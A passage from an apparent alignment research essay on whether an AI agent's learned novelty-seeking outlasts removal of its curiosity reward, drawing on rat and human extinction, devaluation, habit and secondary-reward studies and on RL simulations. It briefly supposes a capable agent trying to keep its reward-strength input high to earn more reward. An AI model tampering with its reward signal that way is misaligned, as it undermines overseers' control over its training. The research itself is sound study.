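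An average has its own drawback, because the expectation falls to a half only after the agent has visited as many unrewarded rooms as rewarded ones. An agent trained on 10,000 rewarded rooms would need 10,000 unrewarded ones. Under the decay formula, once the value has settled, further training doesn't change how many unrewarded rooms this takes.

The 67% increase in Bouton's rats is harder to fit into this version, since their extinction took place in the original box. It fits the model if the other box was strange enough for the rats to infer a completely new cause. They would then fall back on their general expectation of reward, which Gershman and colleagues set at 0.5. By the same logic, an agent that has thoroughly lost its interest in novelty in its training building might regain some of it in a very different environment.

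### Evidence for the models, and their gaps

Experiments on young rats provide some of the best support for the idea of hidden causes. In experiments that Gershman and colleagues discuss, rats that went through both training and extinction before about 22 days of age showed no renewal when they returned to the place of training. Rats that went through extinction after that age did show renewal. The model reproduces this when c is set to 0 for the younger animals, which makes it put all their experiences into one group. Damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, has also abolished renewal in some experiments, but not in others that damaged it by different methods.

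An agent that stores one number for all new rooms resembles the youngest rats. It can't store a different number for a particular building, so whatever it learns about novelty in one building applies in the next. A more capable system would presumably distinguish between situations, because doing so helps with almost every other task, and it would then be more prone to renewal.

Extinguished behaviour may return without a special mechanism. Anselme and Güntürkün describe a deep neural network that controlled a simulated animal on a platform. The network resumed its extinguished behaviour when the original surroundings returned, although nobody had programmed it to do so or given it a signal that the surroundings had changed. This effect, called renewal, occurred only with experience replay, in which the network trains repeatedly on stored memories. Without replay, new learning presumably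 overwrote the old.

Gershman and colleagues acknowledge that their hidden-cause model doesn't produce the partial-reinforcement effect unless they add a cue that differs between training and extinction, whereas the model of Redish and colleagues produces it using the time since the last reward. The hidden-cause model also doesn't explain spontaneous recovery, in which a response can return after a wait of 48 hours. Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert write in *Contextual inference in learning and memory* that a learner infers its situation partly from the passage of time, along with what it senses and how well its actions turn out. An agent with access to a clock could therefore show spontaneous recovery if it came to treat the period long after its unrewarded attempts as a new situation.

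A later version of the theory, in *The computational nature of memory modification*, holds that a learner changes an old memory only when it believes the old cause is active again. If nothing it knows adequately predicts what it observes, it forms a new memory and leaves the old one unchanged. This suggests how programmers might weaken the value of novelty itself instead of teaching the agent an exception. They would lower the curiosity reward in small steps and keep the building, the task and everything else the same, so that no single day looked like the start of a new situation. This approach is inferred from the theory and is not an established result about curiosity rewards. It would also keep some of the reward in place for longer, which is a drawback if Byrnes is right that the danger lies in leaving curiosity on too late.

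By the same theory, a learning copy of the agent that has given up on the grey cupboards may have learned only that they are pointless in this building. To test whether the liking has gone, the programmers should therefore repeat the cupboard test in a building the copy has never seen.

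## Habits and plans after a reward loses its value

In an extinction experiment, a rat learns that the food is gone by pressing a lever and getting none. In other experiments, psychologists reduce the food's value to the rat while it is away from the lever, then check whether it presses less as soon as it returns. A rat that has learned that pressing brings pellets can combine this knowledge with its new dislike of pellets and stop. A rat that has learned only that pressing is worthwhile, or simply to press, will continue until further experience changes its behavior. An agent that has lost its curiosity reward could be like either rat.

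### Testing before the animal can relearn

De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe the standard procedure, outcome devaluation, which Adams and Dickinson developed. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The researchers then devalue the pellets, either by letting the rat eat its fill of them in its home cage or by making it feel sick after eating them. Finally, they return the rat to the lever, which no longer delivers pellets.

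If pellets arrived during the test, the rat would taste one, find it unappealing and press less afterwards. Even a rat that had learned only a stored value for pressing would slow down this way, as the parcel agent does after a few disappointing rooms. Without pellets, an immediate drop has to come from what the rat already knows. Pressing also declines through ordinary extinction when no pellets arrive, so researchers compare pressing for the devalued food with pressing for a food the rat still wants.

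The programmers could run a similar test on the parcel agent. After deleting the curiosity reward, they would place the agent in front of unseen rooms whose doors were already open and let it walk in. With a learning rate of 0.1, 50 such rooms would lower the value of an open doorway from 1 to about 0.005. The agent's stored value for a closed door would still be 0.9, because it would not have opened one since the reward was deleted. The programmers would then freeze its weights and offer it closed doors. An agent that planned one step ahead would predict that opening a door leads to a doorway worth almost nothing, so it would choose new and familiar doors about equally often. An agent that looked up the stored value would still choose the new door 80% of the time.

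### Rats with little training and rats with a lot

Adams reported in 1982 that the amount of training affects how animals respond after a reward loses its value. De Wit and colleagues summarise the rat research as showing that moderately trained animals press a lever less for a food they no longer want, while extensively trained animals keep pressing. *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior* lists the same trend for sucrose pellets, food pellets and alcohol. Rats also become insensitive to devaluation more readily when a press earns food only after some time has passed than when food depends on the number of presses.

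Sensitivity to devaluation may not fall steadily with training. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi (2017) trained rats for 2, 8 or 16 days, with 10 or 11 animals in each group. Each rat then had an hour to eat either the food it had worked for or ordinary chow, followed by three minutes at the lever without reward. The rats with 8 days of training pressed less when they had just filled up on the food from training. As the usual account predicts, the rats with 16 days did not, but neither did those with only 2 days. Rats with little training may press without yet knowing which food the lever brings, so long practice is only one possible reason for an animal to ignore devaluation.

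Daw, Niv and Dayan formalized the standard explanation in 2005. They proposed that the brain values actions in two ways. A planner uses a model of what each action leads to and what that outcome is currently worth, so it can revalue pressing as soon as the rat no longer wants the pellets. A habit system stores a single value for pressing, which changes only when the rat presses and experiences the result. The system with the less uncertain estimate controls behavior. Stored values need many repetitions to become accurate, so the habit system tends to take over late in training.

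If an agent has both a habit system and a planning system, and training shifts control from planning to habit as this account describes, novelty-seeking is more likely to persist after a long-running curiosity reward is removed. The extra training makes the agent rely on the value it has stored for entering a new room instead of working out afresh what the room would bring.

### Attempts to produce habits in people

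De Wit and colleagues tried five times to show the same effect of training in people and failed each time. They compared short and long training on tasks in which participants worked for rewards or avoided something unpleasant.

| Task | Participants | Shortest training | Longest training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Press a pedal to avoid a noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 96 trials per signal |
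| Press a key for coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Press a key for snacks, New York | 64 | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses |
| Press a key for snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | 16 blocks of 20 seconds | 96 blocks of 20 seconds |

In the shock experiment, the researchers disconnected the electrodes from one of the participant's wrists and said that wrist would get no more shocks. Responses to the signal for that wrist then fell by 74 percentage points on average, compared with 2 points for the other wrist. The group with longer training adjusted about as well as the group with shorter training. In the noise experiment, the effect of training fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.062), and the groups did not follow the expected order. The people with the most training were, if anything, more flexible than those in the middle group.

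The two snack experiments repeated the only earlier human study that had found an effect of training length. In that study, Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people for either one day or three. De Wit's team let participants eat one snack until they wanted no more, then tested them without rewards. In New York, both groups worked less for the snack they no longer wanted, and the evidence favoured no effect of training length by about four to one.

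People may need more practice to form habits than a laboratory can give them. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* also reports no effect from five times as much training, but all of it took place in a single session. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* notes that habits outside the laboratory form over weeks or months in familiar surroundings, while participants usually practise for a short time in an unfamiliar room. That study reports that longer training did produce habits in its task.

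The devaluation test may also mislead. A 2022 multi-laboratory study by Pool and colleagues again found no overall effect of training length. One explanation is that the participants were already acting from habit after short training, so longer training made no difference. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) consider another possibility, that the devaluation had not fully worked. Someone who still wants the snack will keep pressing for it deliberately, and the researchers will count this as a habit.

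Researchers can instead change the link between action and reward, so that responding prevents a reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues found that this test did not detect habits in people either (*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, 2025).

Experiments that limit response time give clearer results. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), participants had to switch between two sets of learned responses. Those with extra practice on one set tended to favour it when they had about half a second to a second to respond, but this bias largely disappeared when they had 2.5 to 3 seconds. The extra practice had apparently created a habit that participants could override when they had more time to think.

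The human results suggest testing a planning AI's fast and slow choices separately. A leftover habit of investigating new things might appear only when the system has to act quickly, so a tester who gave it plenty of time would miss the habit. The parcel agent has no planner that could override a habit, so the flexibility of well-trained people provides little evidence about how that agent would behave.

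### Habits without values

If a habit is a stored value, learning what an outcome is now worth should be enough to change the habit, as the Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019) explains. The study it describes, *Habits without Values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019), proposes that habits do not depend on value. In its computer model, taking an action strengthens the tendency to repeat it in the same situation, whether or not it brings a reward. A separate, goal-directed system still pursues rewards and can oppose the habit.

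A simplified version of this idea shows why such a habit could outlast an extinguished value. Let h, a number from 0 to 1, be the strength of the parcel agent's habit of choosing new doors over familiar ones. After each choice, the agent updates it by

h ← h + α(c − h)

where c is 1 if the agent chose a new door and 0 if it chose a familiar one. Reward doesn't appear in the formula, so an empty room strengthens the habit as much as a rewarding one.

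If the agent chooses by habit alone, it picks a new door with probability h. The average value of c is then also h, so the average change in the habit is α(h − h) = 0. The habit may drift up or down by chance, but removing the reward doesn't systematically raise or lower it.

Suppose instead that habit determines nine choices in ten and learned value determines the tenth. Once the value of novelty has faded, the agent picks new and familiar doors equally often on that tenth choice, so the habit drifts slowly towards 0.5. With α at 0.01, it takes about 690 choices to fall from 0.8 to 0.65, halfway to 0.5. At the same learning rate, the stored value of a doorway halves in 69 rooms.

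A stored value and a repetition habit also need opposite treatment. The agent has to enter new rooms and find no reward to lose the value, but it has to walk past new doors and do something else to lose the habit, because every door it opens is further practice. Letting the agent explore freely until the value has gone may therefore maintain the habit. Keeping it away from new doors altogether changes neither, since it never finds a new room unrewarding or practises doing something else at a new door.

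Miller and colleagues show that their model, in which habits form through repetition, reproduces insensitivity to devaluation and the effects of different reward schedules. The stored-value account can also explain why a well-trained rat keeps pressing for food it no longer wants, so insensitivity to devaluation alone doesn't favour their model. A better reason to take it seriously is that people and animals tend to repeat recent choices whatever the outcomes. In a separate chapter, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues note that psychologists since William James have described habits as the product of repetition.

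Most artificial agents have no rule like this. Programmers would have to add one or use a training method with the same effect, such as training a network to imitate what the agent already does.

### A simulated agent that copies itself

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, built an agent with two networks, one of which imitated the other, and then removed its reward. The control network chose the actions and learned to maximise reward, with a penalty for departing from the default network's choices. The default network learned to imitate the control network, with a penalty for being complicated. It therefore learned whatever the agent did often, as long as the pattern was simple.

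In the simulation, an agent earned a reward of 1 half the time when it pressed a lever, and 0.1 every time it chose leisure. After 100 to 2,000 trials, the researchers stopped rewarding the lever. They let the agent keep learning for another 750 trials, then measured how likely it was to press. In one version, the agent earned an extra 1 on half of its leisure trials, so each press meant giving up the chance of a larger reward. In the other, leisure still earned 0.1. The second version is close to deleting a curiosity reward, because one reward disappears and everything else stays the same.

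The longer the agent had trained with the reward, the longer it kept pressing the lever. The control network could adjust quickly after short training, but after long training the default network also favoured pressing, and the penalty for deviating from it slowed the control network's adjustment. The effect was weaker when the researchers removed the default network. They note that damage to part of the striatum, a brain region involved in habits, partly protects rats from the inflexibility that comes with long training.

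A rough calculation from their formula shows how the copying keeps old behaviour going. Suppose the control network finds the best balance between reward and agreement, and the default network then catches up with it completely. With the weight of 0.1 that the researchers put on agreement, each such round multiplies the odds of pressing the lever by

e^((reward for the lever − reward for leisure) / 0.1)

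During training, the lever gives an average reward of 0.5 and leisure gives 0.1, so each round multiplies the odds of choosing the lever by e⁴, or about 55. Once the lever gives no reward and leisure still gives 0.1, each round divides the odds by only about 2.7, so undoing one round of training takes four rounds. If leisure gives the extra reward, it averages 0.6, and a single round divides the odds by about 400.

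If neither option earns any reward, each round multiplies the odds by 1, so they don't change. This applies to the parcel agent when new and familiar rooms are equally useless for deliveries. Departing from the default doesn't increase the control network's reward, and the default keeps copying the control network. Only the complexity penalty could still weaken the habit, and a fixed preference for new doors is probably too simple for that penalty to remove quickly.

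Real networks don't learn in separate rounds, and the simulated agent had only five units in each network. Moskovitz and colleagues were looking for the general pattern seen in animals rather than fitting exact figures. But their agent kept learning throughout the 750 trials, so frozen weights can't explain its persistence.

### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

Behaviour driven by stored values or habits should lag behind a change in what is rewarding. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, showed that behaviour can also change before the animal has a chance to relearn.

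The experiment used 12 rats. When one metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, a pulse of water about three times as salty as the sea flowed through a tube into the rat's mouth, and the rats gaped in disgust. A second lever signalled sugar water, and a third signalled nothing. The rats didn't have to press any of the levers. They soon learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

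After at least 50 pairings, the researchers gave the rats drugs that produce a strong appetite for salt, a state the animals had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although they had only ever found the taste disgusting. Interest in the sugar lever didn't increase, and the rats still mostly ignored the third lever.

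A rat that had stored only a low value for the salt lever could not have done this. The real rats must have remembered that the lever signalled saltiness, so that their brains could work out how attractive saltiness was in their new state. Robinson and Berridge describe this as adding log κ to the learned value, where κ reflects the body's present state. In the state in which the rats were trained, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the learned value is unchanged. If that value is −1, the lever becomes attractive once κ exceeds about 2.7. The formula describes the reversal, but only the memory of the taste can explain why it was specific to salt.

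The experiment also provides some evidence on whether an attraction can disappear, as it would have to when curiosity is turned off. After several days with normal sodium levels, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever, even though they hadn't tasted the very salty water again. However, their response returned only part of the way to the old aversion. The rats had also experienced normal sodium levels during training, whereas an agent that has always had a curiosity reward has never been without one.

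The rats immediately changed how they reacted to a cue. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that in earlier studies, salt-deprived rats often failed to perform a learned action that would get them salt until they had tasted it while deprived. In another study, though, such rats did press more on a lever that had been paired with salt. A change of appetite may therefore immediately alter how attractive a cue is while leaving some learned actions unchanged. If so, an agent might lose its attraction to new objects but keep following the routines that once led it to them.

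### A change of appetite or a missing reward

When a rat runs short of sodium, rising hormone levels affect its brain before it tastes any salt. The drugs in the experiment imitated this hormonal signal. An ordinary artificial agent gets no such signal when a programmer edits its code to remove the curiosity reward. The corridor looks the same as before, so the agent can discover the change only when the reward fails to arrive.

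A planner that checks the current reward function while considering a plan would detect that the curiosity reward is gone before entering a room. Byrnes's hypothetical system would not, because it grades plans by learned value. However, he suggests a separate value estimate for each drive, which would make removing the reward more like a change of appetite.

Programmers could also give the agent an input that shows how strongly it is being rewarded for novelty, and vary that strength during training. The agent could then learn that new rooms are worth 0.9 when the input is 1 and nothing when it is 0. To switch curiosity off, programmers would set both the reward and the input to 0, a combination the agent had already seen in training. This design is inferred from the salt experiment. One drawback is that the agent would have to spend part of its early training without curiosity. A capable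 agent might also try to keep the input high to earn more reward.

An agent that understands language could be told that its curiosity reward has been removed. In the shock experiment, people mostly stopped responding to a signal once they knew that the electrodes for that wrist were disconnected, because they had pressed the pedal only to avoid a shock. An agent that opened doors only to earn curiosity reward would likewise have no reason to continue after hearing the news. But an agent that had come to value new rooms for themselves could understand the news and go on exploring, because the rooms would still be new.

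### A habit whose target is always different

Habits form when a situation and a response keep recurring. Each unseen room is different and is new only once, but the doors and the agent's label for "unseen" stay the same, so the agent could form a habit of seeking novelty in response to those cues.

The default network of Moskovitz and colleagues shows that a habit can follow a general rule. They trained their agent on a version of the Stroop task, in which the name of a colour appears in coloured ink and an instruction asks for either the word or the ink colour. The instruction asked for the word on 80% of trials, and the default network learned to respond to the word and ignore both the ink and the instruction. The task used only two words, but the habitual response depended on which one appeared, much as a reading habit works on sentences the reader has never seen. Similarly, a default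 network might learn to choose whichever door is labelled "unseen".

The parcel agent might equally learn the opposite of novelty-seeking, a habit of returning to its most familiar destinations. In another task, the researchers' agent had to find a goal that was in one corner of a small grid 90% of the time and in the opposite corner the rest of the time. When they removed the control network, the agent always went to the usual corner, even when a cue pointed to the other one.

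Whether novelty-seeking becomes a habit therefore depends largely on how simply the agent represents newness. The parcel agent has a ready-made label for it, so "open the unseen door" is an easy rule to store. An agent that sees through a camera has no such label, so the rule is more complicated. Its default network would more readily learn simpler routines, such as trying handles or moving towards anything that suddenly appears.

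Rat experiments offer some support for the idea that a sudden event can set off a habit. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, the lever's appearance marked the start of each trial, and rats became insensitive to devaluation when they worked for sucrose but not for grain pellets. Each of those groups had only five rats, and the lever was a familiar object that appeared repeatedly. An unfamiliar object might have the same effect by appearing suddenly, but this would be a habit of responding to sudden events rather than to novelty.

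Even a habit tied to newness would cover only the start of an investigation. The agent can turn every door handle the same way, but what it does next depends on what is in the room. If neither its values nor its plans favour exploring further, it will try the handle, perhaps glance inside, and go back to its deliveries.

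## Secondary rewards that outlast the primary reward

Unlike a habit, which can only repeat what the agent already does, a learned value can lead the agent to learn a new action even after the reward that created the value is removed.

Suppose the programmers delete the parcel agent's curiosity reward and then install a button it has never seen. Pressing the button reveals an unopened door for a few seconds. The agent has no habit of pressing it, and new rooms no longer earn any reward. If the agent still learns to press the button, the sight of an unopened door must be acting as a reward.

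A secondary reward, which psychologists also call a conditioned reinforcer, is a cue that an animal will learn to work for after the cue has been paired with a primary reward. The review *The amygdala* describes the strictest test. An animal first learns that a cue, such as a tone, comes before food. The food then stops, and the animal gets two levers, one that turns on the tone and one that does nothing. If it learns to press the lever that turns on the tone, the tone is a secondary reward.

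The action has to be new, since an animal might keep repeating an old one only because food once followed it. The second lever controls for general restlessness. Neither precaution rules out the possibility that the animal likes turning on a sound or a light, which would itself be a small curiosity reward. To rule that out, researchers need a comparison group that heard the tone and got the food at unrelated times.

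### Learning from a cue alone

Value can spread from the door back to the button, just as it spread from the doorway back to the closed door. When the agent first presses the button, by accident, it gets no reward but moves from a situation worth 0 to one worth 0.9. With γ at 0.9, the prediction error is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The learning rule treats this error like one caused by a real reward, so the value of pressing the button goes up.

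Each time, though, the panel closes and nothing follows, so the door loses some of its own value. If the learning rate is 0.1 and we ignore whatever the agent does next, the value of pressing after n presses is

0.081 × n × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹

The figure rises to about 0.31 by the ninth press, then falls, and is below 0.05 after 41 presses. The agent has learned a new way of seeking novelty without a curiosity reward, and loses it only after a few dozen disappointing presses. Programmers would miss this if they watched only the agent's old routes through the building.

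In animals, too, a secondary reward seems to gradually stop motivating behaviour if it keeps appearing without the primary reward, according to *On the origin of the reward function*, Rigoli's (2025) review of how people and animals acquire new goals. Extinguished lever pressing often returns in a different place, but Rigoli says it is still unclear whether extinguished secondary rewards also regain their effect.

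### Fear that outlived its source

In these cases, the animal or agent keeps encountering the cue without receiving the primary reward. It is harder to say whether a cue still works as a reward if the primary reward loses its value while the cue is absent.

Rizley and Rescorla (1972), in *Associations in second-order conditioning and sensory preconditioning*, tested this with fear. Rats first learned that one cue signalled an electric shock. The researchers then presented a second cue followed by the first, with no shock, and the rats came to fear the second cue too, an effect called second-order conditioning. Next, the researchers presented the first cue alone until the rats stopped fearing it. According to the University of Alberta's *Study 5* (1997), a student laboratory guide, the rats still feared the second cue just as much as before.

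The parcel agent would behave like these rats, since walking through open doorways and finding nothing didn't lower its value for a closed door.

The review *Second-Order Conditioning in Humans* (2021) finds that second-order responses in animals largely survive extinction of the first cue, but it lists a 1977 pigeon study by Rashotte and colleagues among the exceptions. The pigeons responded less to the second cue after the first was extinguished. One would expect this from an animal that remembers that the second cue leads to the first and the first leads to food. Once the first cue stops leading to food, the animal has no reason to respond to the second.

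The two results are compatible if animals can learn different things from the same pairings. An animal might connect the second cue with the first cue, with the shock or food itself, or with its own reaction. Its response to the second cue depends on the first cue only if it has connected the two cues. Davey and McKenna suggested in 1983 that a strong reaction such as fear overshadows a neutral light or tone, so a frightened animal connects the second cue with the fear. This can't be the whole explanation, because second-order responses have also persisted in experiments with food. Rigoli describes an experiment by Rescorla in which a light signalled food and a tone signalled the light. After the food lost its value, the animals stopped responding to the light but still responded to the tone.

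Timing may also matter. If the two cues appear together, the first may remind the learner of the second during extinction, and both may weaken. Craddock, Wasserman and colleagues tested this idea on people in *Associative structure of second-order conditioning in humans*. *Second-Order Conditioning in Humans* reports that extinguishing the first cue weakened the second even when the cues had appeared one after the other, which suggests that the participants had learned a chain of associations.

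Other experiments on people had different results. Jara and colleagues told participants that a disease occurred with a substance in the blood and that a chemical caused the disease. After the disease stopped occurring with the substance, participants still rated the chemical as highly as before as a cause of the substance. Davey and Arulampalam paired a shape with a loud noise, and a picture with the shape. After they extinguished the reaction to the shape, participants' skin still reacted more to that picture than to a control picture. But every group that learned the pairings also went through extinction, so the reaction to the picture might have been stronger without it.

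Second-order learning also tends to be short-lived. It usually appears after a few pairings, but with more training the second cue comes to signal that the shock or food is not coming. The value of the parcel agent's button similarly rises and then falls back to 0, but it never becomes negative.

### Working for a cue after its food has lost its value

Second-order experiments measure an animal's reaction to a cue, whereas the strict test measures whether the animal will work to get one. Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement*, combined the strict test with devaluation. Rigoli describes the steps. Rats saw a visual cue and then got sugar water. The researchers then gave them sugar water with lithium chloride, which made them sick and put them off the sugar. Finally, the rats got a lever that turned on the cue.

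The rats learned to press a lever for the cue even though the sugar it had predicted was no longer worth having, which makes this the closest of the animal experiments to deleting a curiosity reward. If they had wanted the cue only because it predicted sugar, they should have had no interest in the lever. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become valuable in itself.

Other experiments found that cues lose some of their power as soon as the food is devalued. In *Reward Devaluation Attenuates Cue-Evoked Sucrose Seeking*, mice had 12 sessions in which a clicking sound accompanied sucrose. Some then had free access to sucrose in their home cages for four to six days, while others had free access to chow. When the clicker sounded again without any sucrose, the mice that had been drinking sucrose went to the dispenser less.

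The dopamine response to a cue can drop just as fast. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, animals freely ate either the pellets used in the experiment or ordinary chow for 30 minutes. Their dopamine response to a cue for the pellets fell immediately in both cases and recovered after more pairings of cue and pellet. This is in tension with Parkinson's result, because if animals learn to work for a cue from the value carried by the dopamine response, they should learn poorly when the cue signals food they don't want.

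The results probably differ partly because the experiments measured different things. A mouse that goes to the dispenser is looking for sucrose, and has little reason to look once it has had plenty. A rat that presses a lever for a light gets the light every time. Rigoli argues that a cue can have two kinds of value at once, one that depends on the food and one that doesn't. The methods also differed in how long their effects last, since fullness wears off but a learned disgust for sugar persists.

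Amaya, Stott and Smith (2020), in *Sign-tracking behavior is sensitive to outcome devaluation in a devaluation context-dependent manner*, studied rats that had come to approach and handle a lever because its appearance signalled food. Whether the rats' interest in the lever fell after they learned to dislike the food depended on where they had learned to dislike it. A cue may therefore appear to have a value of its own when the animal has simply not applied its new dislike to the place where it is tested. Nobody has checked whether longer training makes a secondary reward harder to devalue, although Rigoli thinks it might, as it does for lever pressing in rats.

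### Places where rats found new objects

All these experiments used food or shock, but Rick Bevins and colleagues used novelty as the reward. Their rats repeatedly found new objects in one compartment of a box and nothing in the other, and came to prefer the compartment where the objects had been, even when it was empty. Both compartments were familiar by then, so they differed in what the rats had found there. Novelty, like food, can evidently give value to something familiar.

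This kind of test shows whether a preference exists. To measure how long it lasts, researchers would have to keep returning the rats to the empty compartment and count the visits until they no longer favoured it.

Even a preference that lasted for months would be hard to interpret, because the rats are still curious. A rat may return to the compartment hoping to find another new object, which it would still enjoy. An experiment equivalent to Parkinson's would make new objects unrewarding somewhere else, then let the rat choose between the original compartments again. If it still went to the compartment where it had found new objects, it would be attached to a familiar place, like the parcel agent with its preference for room 17, and might have no interest in new places.

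### What a curious AI might come to like

A general AI with a curiosity reward would have many more cues to learn from than a rat in a box. Some would be objects and some would be events in its own thinking.

| Cue | How curiosity could give it value | What would make the value fade |
|---|---|---|
| An unexplored room | Entering it earned the reward | Entering new rooms and getting nothing |
| An unread file | Its contents were surprising | Reading new files and getting nothing |
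| A search box | It turned up unread files | Unread files lose value, and then the system searches again |
| The feeling of a question | It came just before finding something out | Finding answers, in many subjects, that earn nothing |

The search box is a second-order cue. If the system keeps receiving new files from its users but gets no reward for reading them, unread files will lose their value while the search box keeps its value, as the second cue did for Rizley and Rescorla's rats. The system may then keep searching for files that it no longer values.

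The feeling of having a question is probably the most important cue in the table. In Byrnes's account, credit for a reward goes largely to whatever thought is active at the time, and just before a discovery that thought will often be something like "why did that happen?" This cue can arise in any building and any subject. It will also keep some of its value after the curiosity reward is removed, because noticing a gap in one's knowledge often helps with the task.

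A system might also generalise from such cues to a broader goal. Rigoli imagines a person who has learned, through other people's approval, to like attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and deferring to their parents. The person may eventually conclude that they value respect for tradition, and pursue it in situations where nobody ever rewarded them for it. Similarly, a system that had come to like unread files, unexplored rooms and open questions might come to like finding things out in general, even in a field that didn't exist when the curiosity reward was on. Rigoli says this explanation of abstract goals is speculative and untested.

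Rigoli has also proposed that a cue gains more value if it predicts a primary reward in many different contexts. On this view, someone who has spent money in several markets values it more than someone who has spent it in only one. A curiosity reward would make the unknown such a cue, because the unknown would predict reward in every subject the system studies. So far the evidence for the proposal is circumstantial. B. F. Skinner's related idea, that cues become stronger when they predict several *kinds* of reward, has had modest experimental support at best.

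People acquire most of their ethical values in childhood and adolescence and largely keep them. Rigoli takes this as a hint that acquired goals form early and then resist change, which is another reason to worry about early rewards. If artificial agents are similar, programmers who used a curiosity reward only at the start of training would be using it when it is most likely to have a lasting effect. But adults usually still live among people who approve of their values, so in most cases the original reward, approval, has never stopped. The parcel agent's curiosity reward does stop, so its novelty-seeking may not persist in the way human values do.

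### Means, ends and the loss of a source

We usually distinguish between wanting something as a means and wanting it as an end. If an agent kept that distinction, removing its curiosity reward would cause little trouble, because it would have no reason to keep pursuing anything it had wanted only as a means to that reward.

Byrnes used to argue, in an earlier version of his series, that the brain's algorithms contain no deep distinction between wanting something as a means and wanting it for its own sake, and that the computation looks the same for a thought of either kind. His example was his first smartphone. At first he pulled it out to check Twitter, and had no particular wish to pull it out for its own sake. After a while he acquired a preference for pulling it out, and did so without knowing why.

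He deleted that passage in January 2026, explaining that everything in it was wrong, confused or redundant. He didn't say which parts were which, so the claim has to be judged on its merits.

The parcel agent values a closed door at 0.9, and the number would be the same if closed doors had been rewarding in themselves. Whether a cue is rewarding in itself seems to make more difference in rats. Rigoli describes an experiment in which K. A. Burke and colleagues damaged rats' orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. The results indicated that the region matters when a rat works for a cue as a means to food, but not when it works for the cue itself. If that is right, the brain handles the two at least partly in different places.

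However, Rigoli uses "end" in a weak sense. The rat works for the light even after the sugar has become disgusting, but the light got its value from the sugar and will lose it if it keeps appearing without the sugar. Someone who says they value knowledge as an end normally means more than that it hasn't lost its value yet.

If Twitter closed down, someone who takes out their phone only to check Twitter would stop when they heard the news, but someone who has come to like taking out the phone would keep doing it for a while despite the news.

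Even an agent that plans its actions might be slow to stop seeking something that is no longer rewarding, if it doesn't understand that the reward has changed. Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, then fed some of them until they were full. When pressing no longer brought any food, the full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. They had only ever eaten this food while hungry, and apparently hadn't learned that it would be worth less to them when full. When pressing did bring food, the full rats stopped after a few trials. An AI that has never encountered anything new without a curiosity reward is in the same position. After the reward is removed, it may still plan to reach new things because it expects them to be as rewarding as before.

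Byrnes never thought an AI had to be as confused as people are about why it likes things. In the deleted passage, he imagined a system that kept a record of how it came to like each thing, such as a link from an innate drive to Twitter and another from Twitter to the phone. He wasn't sure this could work. His idea of a separate value estimate for each drive, which is still in the series, achieves part of the same thing. The estimates can show which drive makes a plan appealing, even when ten or more steps separate the two.

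## Artificial agents after a training reward is removed

Researchers can delete one term of an artificial agent's reward and let training continue, which they can't do with a rat. Prasad (2026) ran a direct test of this kind in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, although the deleted rewards weren't curiosity rewards.

To model psychological disorders, Prasad trained agents in small grid worlds. The agents saw only the 7 × 7 squares in front of them and could turn left, turn right or step forward. They earned a task reward for reaching a goal. Prasad distorted their training, for example by adding a bonus for every step on a "drug" tile in the corner opposite the goal. Prasad then trained the most severely distorted agents further, some with the distortion still in place and some without it. The table gives averages over five runs.

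| Distortion in training | What Prasad measured | Distortion kept | Distortion removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for being on a "drug" tile | Share of time on the tile | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Bonus for returning to a checkpoint | Rate of checking | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Penalty when threats were out of view | Death rate | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Penalty when threats were in view | Choice of a richer goal near lava | 0.00 | 0.20 |
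| Shock on the short route to the goal | Use of the short route | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Cost for each step forward | Share of actions that were steps forward | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Heavy discounting of later rewards | Choice of a larger, later reward | 0.11 | 0.00 |

Agents stopped drug-seeking and checking, and they stopped the reckless approach to lava that had been killing them. Prasad reports that this happened immediately, because the reward from the goal took over again. Avoidance mostly persisted. Its two averages of 0.20 each have a margin of error of 0.39, which is what five runs give if one agent recovers completely and four don't recover at all.

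### Why approach ended and avoidance lasted

An agent on the drug tile, which used to give a bonus, receives less reward at each step than it predicted, so ordinary learning corrects the prediction.

The agents that avoided lava could choose between two equally distant goals. One lay behind a corridor lined with lava, and the other was in the open but worth only 0.15 times as much. Because the agents lost reward whenever lava was in view, they learned to take the open route. Removing the penalty made the corridor the better choice, but an agent that never enters the corridor can't discover this, so it keeps collecting the smaller reward.

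Approach behaviour doesn't always correct itself, though. The agents with heavy discounting had learned to take a reward of 0.5 about three steps away instead of a reward of 1 about nine steps away. With the normal discount factor of 0.99, the far reward is worth 0.91 at the start and the near one 0.49, yet none of the agents switched. The near reward still arrived as expected, so nothing prompted them to try anything else. Whether a behaviour fades seems to depend less on whether it is approach or avoidance than on whether it exposes the agent to evidence that something has changed.

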